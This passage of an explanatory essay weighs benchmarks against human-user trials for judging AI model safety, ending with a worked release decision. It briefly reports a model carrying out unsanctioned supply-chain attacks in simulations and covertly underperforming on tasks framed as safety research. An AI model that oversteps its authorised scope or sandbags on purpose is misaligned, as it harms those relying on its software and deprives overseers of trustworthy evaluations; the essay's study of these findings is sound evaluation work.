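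Claims that use broader words such as "harmless" or "aligned" are harder to support. The Oxford reviewers judged nearly half of all benchmark definitions contested and singled out alignment benchmarks, so two careful testers can reach different verdicts on one model. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol because, in its tests, Astra was better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In September 2026 AISI reported that in its simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both can be true if the model behaves better in most situations and worse in some. A single alignment score would hide that difference, so a developer should name the behaviour and the situation it tested.

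Behaviour can also depend on how testers describe a task. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research and about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. Testers who used only one framing would have missed the gap. A safety test should therefore present the same request in several ways and report the worst result along with the average.

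Even a well-designed set of such tests leaves out harms that build up over weeks of conversation. Whether a model is "safe to release" also depends partly on how much risk is acceptable. Tests can't determine that limit, so the people responsible have to set it, preferably before they see the scores.

### The case for relying on benchmarks

Benchmarks are faster to run than trials with human users. Companies typically have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and launching it, according to METR. The biology trial took eight weeks, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Even an excellent trial may end too late to inform the decision to launch a model.

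Benchmarks are repeatable. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports results for two OpenAI models on the same 226 hacking challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. User trials are harder to compare over time because the participants change along with the models. METR's second developer trial had different people, lower pay and a different mix of tasks than its first.

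Benchmarks may be most valuable as an early warning. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said its preliminary evaluations were strong enough that it could not rule out the "Critical" level of cyber ability, at which a model can attack many hardened real systems without human help. Trends can give even more notice. AISI estimates the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. It calls such measures "inexact predictors" but uses them to follow the direction of progress. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. A series of user trials could not have detected that change within three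 months.

Trials with human users are not necessarily more expensive than benchmarks. METR puts the cost of the biology trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for one leading biology benchmark and $2.9 million for another. Developers can reuse a benchmark on each new model, but METR points out that most benchmarks now become too easy for models within months. Adding another model to a trial is straightforward once participants have been recruited.

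Benchmarks can become more realistic too. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced one with 100 routine laboratory tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that older benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. The new benchmark better supports claims about what a model can do alone, but it cannot show whether a novice would ask the right question or follow the answer.

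Bean and colleagues want developers to test models with real users before release because the medical trial found failures that neither exam questions nor simulated patients had predicted. They are right about any claim that people benefit, since repeating a test that doesn't measure benefit can't show it. But their position goes too far as a rule for all safety testing. A user trial would have added nothing to the finding that GPT-6.2 Astra can compromise a network by itself, and waiting for one would have delayed the warning.

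A high score on a dangerous task is reason enough for caution, even if novices can't yet use the ability, but a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get the model to perform well. According to METR, companies could once help rule out biological risk by showing that models scored below experts. Models now beat experts on most of those tests, so benchmarks can no longer help rule out that risk, and trials with human users have to provide some of the evidence.

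### A release decision that uses both

METR proposes running benchmarks on every new model and a large trial about every six months to check what the scores mean for users. Suppose a company plans to launch a chatbot model in three weeks. It keeps the model on its own servers, so it can change the safeguards later.

Four months ago the company finished a trial of its previous model, in which novices attempted harmless stand-ins for dangerous laboratory work. Of the 300 people without the model, 6% succeeded, compared with 8% of the 300 who had access to it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +6 percentage points. The company had decided beforehand that a rise of 10 points would require stronger safeguards, so the previous model stayed below that threshold.

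The company now gives both models the same 500 private biology questions. The old model gets 305 right and the new one 315. Their results differ on 80 questions, so the new model's lead is estimated to be between −1.5 and +5.5 percentage points. Outside testers spend a week improving the new model's instructions and tools and find no sudden jump. The company can reasonably apply the old trial's result to the new model and launch it with the same safeguards. This assumes that a modest rise in scores brings only a modest rise in novices' success. One trial can't test that assumption, but after several the company could compare changes in scores with changes in what novices achieved.

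If the new model had answered 390 questions correctly, the old trial would no longer be a good guide. A new trial would need eight weeks of laboratory work and the company has only three, so it could launch with stricter filters on biology, have experts measure how long it takes to break them, and start the trial immediately. It would relax the filters only if the trial ruled out a 10-point rise. METR considers a few months of higher risk potentially tolerable when misuse is unlikely and the company can still tighten its safeguards. A company that published the model's weights for anyone to download could not tighten them afterward, so it would have to finish the trial first.

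The company's marketing department also wants to say that the model helps people decide whether to see a doctor. This testing doesn't support that claim, and a high score on medical questions wouldn't either. The company would need a trial like the Oxford one. It can launch a general chatbot without making the claim. But if it is selling a health adviser, it should run the trial before the launch, because people will rely on the product for such decisions whatever the advertising says.
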